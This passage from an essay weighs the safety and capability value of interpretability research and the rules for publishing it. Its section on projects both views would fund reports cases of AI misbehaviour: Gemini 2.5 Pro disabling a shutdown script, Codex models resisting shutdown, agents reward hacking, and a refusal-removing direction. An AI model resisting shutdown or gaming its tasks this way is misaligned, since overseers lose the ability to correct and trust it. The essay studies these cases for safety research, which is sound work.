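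This probably reduces the kind of spillover that Soares feared. Auditors get some protection from a partial understanding of models, before anyone has the deep insights that might transform model design. However, practical tools are easier to put into products and training runs, so they may cause more spillover even as less comes from ideas.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries in this way, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. The post concedes that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but argues that too many researchers already do. Cammarata objects more directly that the ambitious project may be feasible after all. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, found that roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job and only 2% to 4% remained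 unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how a model reaches a decision. But if Cammarata is right, both the safety value and the capability value of interpretability could be much larger than DeepMind now expects.

### Projects that both views would fund

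DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance is an easy case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a set of mathematics problems on a computer. Gemini learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished the set, and it had access to the script that controlled the shutdown. It sometimes disabled the script, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

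The team read Gemini's written reasoning and found that its apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the team told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. On the tool view, the Gemini study found a badly specified task and an easy fix, and on the agent view, it ruled out a more alarming explanation in one case. The study seems unlikely to make any model cheaper to train. It also didn't use activations, but the DeepMind team doesn't see that as a problem.

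Anthropic's monitoring and incident investigations should appeal to both sides too. A company whose systems Claude had broken into would want to know why, whether or not it believed that AI could have goals. The autoencoders that turn activations into written descriptions help with this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in something like an automated version of Olah's auditing game, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The autoencoders can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user's gender or occupation, which has an obvious commercial use. That use is mainly a privacy problem and wouldn't bring powerful AI forward.

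Another good candidate is research on unlearning, which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which matters both to people worried about hackers and to people worried about a scheming model.

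### Projects that would still divide them

Some work from the same teams is harder to agree on. In one project described in the DeepMind post, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what language models learn when developers train them to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from, token by token. The big differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was fairly good at continuing, so it could apparently backtrack already but didn't start doing so at the right points.

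They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model decided only when to backtrack, with a steering vector making the base model do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. On the tool view this is an excellent result, because it explains an expensive stage of training and suggests a cheaper way to get some of its benefit. On the agent view, suggesting that cheaper way is the problem. Auditors may gain something from knowing what reasoning training adds, but it's easier to see how an engineer would use the result.

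Steering with individual neurons is a milder case. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as vectors that researchers had to train, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The savings for product developers are probably small, so under the decision rule a modest gain in auditing would justify the work.

Anthropic's basic science of generalisation is the hardest to classify. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, so training a model to have good character may change its behaviour only in situations like the training examples. If researchers learned why, they could make honesty carry over to more situations. Developers could use the same knowledge to train a model to program well on fewer examples. Both uses are attractive on the tool view. On the agent view, the answer depends on which effect is larger.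 If the knowledge saved 5% of training computation and every developer adopted it, the invented rate of 5 points a year would put A at about 0.14 points, and the research would have to lower the risk by at least that much to avoid making a catastrophe more likely. It could plausibly do so if poor generalisation is one of the main obstacles to a trustworthy model and developers apply what they learn to honesty as well as to code.

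## Publication rules each view supports

Researchers have to decide who gets to read their findings. Most of the arguments over that decision date from spring 2023, when H3 had made capabilities spillover look like a practical problem. On the tool view the answer is fairly simple, but people who fear dangerous agents have proposed several incompatible rules.

### Open papers and shared tools

If the harm from AI depends mainly on how people deploy it, a paper that makes every model slightly cheaper to train does little damage. The same paper may help a hospital find out why its model fails, and the more people read it, the sooner someone will catch its mistakes. So the tool view supports open papers, code and tools. The exception is a finding useful mostly for one kind of misuse, such as a method for removing a model's safeguards.

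Narayanan and Kapoor make a related case about access to powerful AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain a capability, with resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and keep working. They doubt that nonproliferation can succeed, because many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, a rich state can easily afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms keep lowering the price for everyone else.

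They also think restrictions create dangers. When many products run on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, just as shared flaws let worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce will be badly prepared if somebody leaks a model's weights. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs. This is especially true of interpretability research, and Goodfire's work on Olmo was possible only because of Ai2's openness.

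Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their recommendations, including releasing open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is difficult to apply to publication, because nobody can withdraw a paper that people have already read. They would also reject any decision rule that needs a probability of catastrophe, because they think such estimates have no sound basis.

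1a3orn, a commenter on Soares's post, gave a different reason for openness. In 1a3orn's view, people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they think of interpretability as a theory that a big insight will complete. It is also a set of tools, and "technology becomes good because it is used". PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained, corrected a line of documentation, added an option or rewrote a component. 1a3orn hoped for an interpretability package that every PyTorch user would have. 1a3orn thought it would probably speed up capabilities, but would have accepted six months of faster capabilities in exchange for a world where people routinely look inside their models.

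Suppose each useful change makes a tool 10% better. A public tool that gets 20 such changes in a year ends up 6.7 times as good (1.1²⁰), while a private one that gets five ends up 1.6 times as good. Real improvements don't multiply this neatly, and AI agents can now make many of the small fixes that used to take many volunteers. But a closed group still wouldn't find out what goes wrong when strangers apply the tool to models the group hasn't tried. The argument is much weaker for ideas, because an engineer can use a new theory of why transformers learn efficiently without waiting for thousands of people to improve it.

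### Differential publishing

On the agent view, publishing a finding may lead to powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time for safety research, but keeping it secret means other safety researchers have to spend time rediscovering it.

In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a compromise called differential publishing, in which researchers decide how widely to share a finding by comparing its use for safety with its use for capabilities. They thought publication was good by default because alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, newcomers can't build on documents they never see, and researchers check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it. They thought only findings with a high potential to advance capabilities should be shared with a small group first.

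They described four steps, each with a larger audience than the one before:

| Form of publication | Likely readers | What the researchers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Private draft | A few people trusted to keep it confidential, usually no newcomers | Comments from people who can use the work |
| Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Probably the highest share of safety-minded readers of any public venue | A wider safety audience, including newcomers |
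| Public preprint | Academic researchers as well | Recognition as research, which blog posts rarely get |
| Paper at a top conference | A larger and more mixed group | Academic reputation |

The value and risk of each step towards wider publication depend on who the additional readers are. As an invented example, suppose a forum post would reach 600 safety researchers and 400 other people, while a preprint would reach 900 safety researchers and 9,000 others. Choosing the preprint adds 300 safety researchers and 8,600 others. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of a project's direct safety benefit came from a fairly small community working on similar problems, so for a risky finding the wider audience adds little direct safety benefit. Findings can also spread further than the chosen step was meant to allow. Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after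 it has memorised its training data, spread widely among academics after a thread about it went viral on Twitter.

Hobbhahn and Chan sorted findings roughly by type. They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest, because these can change architectures or training. Probes and other detection methods seemed less risky to them, and they saw very little risk in one more example of a known mechanism.

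The history of attention does not support this sorting very well. Induction heads were the sort of basic insight that Hobbhahn and Chan would have shown to a small circle first, and Hobbhahn and Chan cited two capabilities papers that the work had motivated. But a delay would probably have slowed H3's designers only a little, and every safety researcher outside the circle would have had to wait too.

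Probes look riskier to publish than they did in 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan mentioned that companies might train their models against published tests for deception, a danger unrelated to faster capabilities. They also worried that future AIs would read about how people measure their safety, and they didn't expect any filter on what AIs read to be completely reliable. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* described probes that detect cheating by AI agents in real time. By the 2023 sorting, these probes are an easy case for wide release, and companies can use them immediately to monitor their agents. But developers could also train models against the probes, which would spoil them as a held-out test.

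So researchers need to consider both whether a finding speeds up capabilities and whether training could spoil it. For a probe, they could publish the method but withhold some examples of cheating, which auditors could later use to check whether the probe still works on a given model.

### Soares's closed network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares favoured a stricter arrangement, a network of people from different organisations who would share their findings freely with one another and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would make the network large and keep it closed to the rest of the world until people understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

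He acknowledged that sharing insights less widely would slow research and hinder the growth he thought the field needed. Since he thought the dangerous insights were still some way off, his position amounts to publishing now and sharing less later.

Researchers would then have to recognize when to stop publishing. One commenter on Soares's post proposed to "go dark once it feels like you're really getting somewhere". By then, earlier papers may already contain most of the ideas. A well-known group that suddenly stops publishing also gives its competitors a strong hint that it has found something.

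The same commenter wanted a central list of trusted people and organisations, standard ways for them to communicate at different levels of security, and perhaps a forum kept off the public internet. Bushnaq also wanted the field to prepare early. He suggested confidentiality agreements, even ones based only on honour, because researchers who waited might have to make such arrangements when they had the least time to spare.

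### Nanda's open field and Casper's objection

Nanda wanted interpretability to become a large field with many academics, and was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". Some of those academics would be excited about capabilities, so Nanda considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice to publish, but suggested asking whether a finished result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Nanda thought less direct effects, such as someone else later building on a basic insight, were too hard to trace to be worth agonising over.

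This rule is much easier to apply than fully comparing safety and capability value. It would also allow publication of nearly everything that worried Soares, because the insights he had in mind would greatly improve people's understanding. That seems acceptable for ordinary findings, given how little the indirect route from induction heads contributed to leading models, but less so for a rare finding with a very large effect. Another person Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, identified only as Richard, would publish almost everything and thought the field had far bigger problems.

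An academic at the University of Melbourne argued for recruiting university researchers aggressively. Colleagues there were already publishing a lot of what the safety community would call capabilities work. If they switched to interpretability, they would still publish, and would probably drift towards topics useful for both safety and capabilities, but the academic thought this would be better than their current work. The academic also pointed out that successful recruitment would reduce the safety community's influence over publishing. This makes Soares's sequence harder to carry out, because a field full of people who need papers for their careers is unlikely to stop publishing when a few safety researchers decide it is time.

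Casper argued that work too risky to publish is often better not done at all. A secret result can still leak, and people who hear about it can misuse or copy it. Casper allowed for exceptions, such as helping a more cautious developer stay competitive, but wanted people who do risky work to have no financial stake in the outcome.

This rule has the advantage that nobody has to keep a secret. But it works only when people can see the risk beforehand, which Nanda conceded can be hard. A team that chooses a safe-looking project may still find something dangerous, and then it has to make the same decision about publishing as any other team. Casper's rule and Nanda's emphasis on choosing projects well therefore reduce the number of hard publishing decisions, but they don't replace differential publishing.

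### When publication helps defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had already offered a more general way to think about publishing risky research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). They compare how much a publication helps people who would misuse the knowledge with how much it helps those who would guard against misuse.

Publishing a finding helps attackers little if they would have learned it anyway or can't use it. Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a finding. Ten would discover it themselves, and 70 couldn't apply it even after reading the paper. Publication then helps the remaining 20, who are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it. Defenders benefit only if an adequate defence exists and they can put it in place.

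According to Shevlane and Dafoe, AI researchers had taken many of their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A researcher reports a bug privately, the company writes a fix and installs it on millions of machines, and the researcher then publishes the details. They argue that nobody can assume publishing AI research will also help defenders more.

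Interpretability has examples of both kinds. If researchers find a direction that switches off refusals in a model that runs only on a company's own servers, they can warn the company, which can change the model or add a filter before the paper comes out. If the model's weights are public, thousands of people may already have copies, and anyone who doesn't want a fix can ignore it. So a reasonable exception for people with the tool view is to hold back the working details when a finding makes misuse much easier and nobody can fix the problem.

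The framework needs some adapting for capabilities spillover, because the "attackers" are companies that mean no harm and just want a better model. Leading developers can use almost anything they read, but they are also the most likely to have found it already. Small teams can understand a paper on training efficiency but lack the computing power to benefit much from it. Publication may therefore most help strong companies that are slightly behind the leaders. That wouldn't necessarily make the most powerful model arrive sooner, but it would reduce the leaders' advantage. This worries people with the agent view, because a company with close rivals has less room to slow down.

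The defenders in this case are safety researchers, and how much a finding helps them depends heavily on what kind it is. Auditors can use a fix for a broken safety test the week it appears, but a cheaper way to train models helps them only by making experiments more affordable.

### Who decides

Researchers usually decide for themselves whether to publish a finding, and most of them need publications. Hobbhahn and Chan advised junior people to ask someone more senior, which should help, though many senior people work for companies with commercial reasons to prefer one answer.

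Even a team with good judgment has limited control over whether a finding is published, since other teams may have the same finding. Suppose five teams independently discover something that would do net harm if released, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is harmless. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Giving several people a veto creates the opposite problem, because good papers are more likely to be blocked. If each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good paper, together they will block 41% of good papers (1 − 0.9⁵). Both figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but reviewers who know each other tend to share blind spots.

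Most mistaken decisions about whether to publish a paper have little effect. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a small number of findings to account for most of the effect on both safety and capabilities. Their example was a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Such a breakthrough might make a model's computations much easier to read, and might also cut the computation that transformers need by a factor of ten. At the central estimate, a tenfold saving would equal about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

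A researcher's own experience is therefore a poor guide. If one finding in 100 is dangerous, someone who publishes five has a 95% chance that none of them is. It makes more sense to publish ordinary papers with little review and carefully review the few that could change how people build models. But a finding that important for capabilities may also be the one that safety researchers most need. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that findings more useful for capabilities were probably also more useful for safety, and Nanda considered work on superposition well worth the risk of advancing capabilities.

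Participants in the 2023 debate also disagreed about whether interpretability needed a special rule. One commenter, comparing it with nuclear physics, argued that it makes sense to withhold a particular result that could help build a bomb, as physicists once did with work on reactor materials, but that withholding physics in general because of a vague connection with bombs would achieve nothing. Another replied that anyone trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible would want to hire Chris Olah. On that view, the whole field deserves some caution even when nobody can name a dangerous application.

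### What secrecy costs safety research

Openness has helped researchers find errors in interpretability research. Garg, for example, cast doubt on some influential claims about what language models represent. If those claims had circulated only in private drafts, fewer people could have checked them, and the people relying on them would mostly have been friends of the researchers who made them.

Evidence is also more useful to governments when outsiders can examine it. One participant in the 2023 debate suggested that interpretability might settle some long-running arguments about how difficult alignment is, which could help governments deal with the problem even if interpretability made it no easier to solve. A closed network might convince its own members that AI was dangerous, but it would have trouble convincing a legislator who couldn't examine the evidence. Another participant thought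 secrecy would deter potential recruits and lead outsiders to assume the worst about the field.

James Payor, who favoured less publication, thought people overestimated these benefits. Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which includes the research on induction heads, but expected that publishing it had been pretty harmful. Nanda answered that such work could draw many excellent researchers into interpretability. Payor replied that it also attracted people who wanted to build better architectures, citing Hyena, and preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops.

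As an alternative, Payor mostly proposed keeping findings within a single research group, "in the absence of better ideas". Payor also suggested a site where researchers could choose their readers and have them agree in writing not to use the work for capabilities, but couldn't quite picture it working.

Any such group becomes more likely to leak as it grows. If each member has a 2% chance a year of leaking a secret, a group of ten has an 18% chance of a leak within a year, and a group of fifty has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But a group small enough to keep its secrets may have too few people to make much use of them. A promise not to advance capabilities is also hard to enforce, because a member who moves to a company building large models can't forget what they know, and may not notice when an old idea influences a new design.

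Secrecy could also change who leads the field. A commenter on Soares's post argued that the researchers who agree to hold back will mostly be those who worry about alignment, leaving the fastest-moving AI projects to be run by people who like to share their work and expect AI to turn out safe without special effort. This is a better argument against unilateral restraint on capabilities work than against a closed interpretability group, whose members presumably weren't going to build the fastest systems.

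### DeepMind's publication delays

Commercial secrecy has spread faster than any publication rules the safety community designed. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the original transformer papers under the new rules.

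The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind slowed publication to keep a competitive edge, according to the summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and to the wider research community.

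A six-month embargo resembles differential publishing in form. It reduces spillover more than it might seem to, because it takes up to six months off the time that publication would save rivals. If rivals would have rediscovered a finding within four months, publishing it after six saves them no time. If they would have needed nine months, it saves them three months instead of nine. But outside safety researchers also have to wait six months, unless the company shows them a draft.

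The purpose differs, though, and so do some of the results. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work that showed its own models performing poorly or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. People with either view of AI would normally want to know about weaknesses in widely used models. A safety-minded reviewer might delay such a paper for a few weeks to let the developer fix the fault, but wouldn't suppress it to avoid embarrassment.

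These are the choices that each approach would probably lead to:

| Finding | Tool view | Differential publishing | Commercial secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training with little safety value | Publish | Small circle, if anyone | Keep private or delay |
| Probe that detects cheating | Publish with code | Publish the method, keep some test examples back | Publish unless it helps rivals |
| Serious fault in a popular model | Publish after warning the developer | Publish after warning the developer | Tempting to suppress |
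| Way to strip safeguards from open models | Hold back working details | Hold back working details | Little reason to care unless it hurts the company |

In The Next Web's article, the head of Iris.ai, a European AI company, made the opposite complaint, warning that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. Someone with the agent view might see slower innovation as their only benefit. But the rules didn't stop DeepMind from publishing interpretability work. Eight months later, its interpretability team published its hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model, which differential publishing might well have limited to a smaller group of readers.

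### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. They are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how AI models behave.

Goodfire, whose role differs from the others', will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The main aim is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz welcomed the help with interpretability but thought the arrangement looked a lot like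 contract work.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz says Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. This suggests that at least one leading developer pays close attention to basic interpretability research.

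This arrangement shares findings first with researchers at one of the companies most able to advance capabilities, and with everyone else later, whereas Soares wanted his network to share them first with people who had promised not to advance capabilities. Debugging a training run can remove a dangerous behavior, but it can also save a company a great deal of wasted computation, and an outsider would struggle to tell how much each contributed to the benefit.

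There is still a good safety argument for doing this research inside AI companies. The most powerful models are closed, so researchers have to work there to study them, and the people training a model are the ones who can correct a dangerous fault quickly. The public description also doesn't mention rewarding a model for scoring well on a probe, which Goodfire's critics had feared most. Using a probe to find a fault and then fixing the data puts far less pressure on the model to hide things than rewarding it that way would.

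The other assessors have published more detailed terms, which give some idea of what outsiders will be able to read. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, for which Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI will see the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other private information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo has similar terms, quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

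These terms are a workable version of differential publishing because they let an assessor warn the public about a problem without telling rivals how to build the model. Their weak point is the rule on internal models. A developer often hasn't released its newest and most capable systems, so the public will hear least about the models that most worry people with the agent view. The board committee will hear about them, and much depends on whether it acts on what it reads.

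### Whether secrecy inside a leading developer limits spillover

A company that keeps a finding secret still uses it, so secrecy stops the finding from improving rivals' AI capabilities but not the company's own. How secrecy affects when powerful AI arrives therefore depends on who made the discovery.

Suppose one developer leads and a rival is 90 days behind. One of them finds a method that saves 20% of training computation, which is worth about 45 days at the central estimate, and everyone who knows about the method adopts it at once. There are four possible outcomes:

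| Who finds the method | What they do | When the most powerful model arrives | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Publishes | 45 days earlier | 90 days |
| Leader | Keeps it private | 45 days earlier | 135 days |
| Rival | Publishes | 45 days earlier | 90 days |
| Rival | Keeps it private | No change | 45 days |

If the leader makes the discovery, keeping it private doesn't delay the most powerful model and only widens the gap between the leader and its rival. People with the agent view might still prefer that, because the leader could spend the extra 45 days on safety and be no worse off against its rival than before. Anthropic's training delay shows that a leading company will sometimes do this. But a company could equally use the larger gap to win customers, and secrecy doesn't make it more likely to choose safety.

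If the rival keeps the method private, the most powerful model arrives no earlier, but the race gets closer. Withholding a discovery helps most clearly when it was made by someone who isn't building large models, such as a university group or a nonprofit. Nobody then uses it for capabilities until another team works it out. So the case for secrecy is strongest for independent researchers and weakest for leading developers, although the developers keep far more secrets.

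Spillover inside a company may not require a written report. In the 2023 debate, one commenter suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team felt pressure to produce insights that colleagues working on capabilities would find exciting. Others doubted this, and thought the team chose its own research and would be happy to improve understanding of networks without making them any smarter. Even if they were right about the team's motives, engineers who talk with interpretability researchers can learn about a result long before any outside reader.

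Researchers who change jobs can also take secrets with them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the research company Zeki Data on researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year. Anthropic hired 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%, for a total of 60%. Not all of them knew secrets, and some were probably bound by confidentiality agreements, but a six-month embargo on papers can't do much to stop people from sharing ideas they remember.

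The embargo may have made this worse. Zeki's researchers think tighter publication rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who care about research, but the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mostly mentioned money, morale and Google's position in the AI race. If the rules did drive some people out, they helped competitors gain researchers who knew the ideas the rules were meant to protect.
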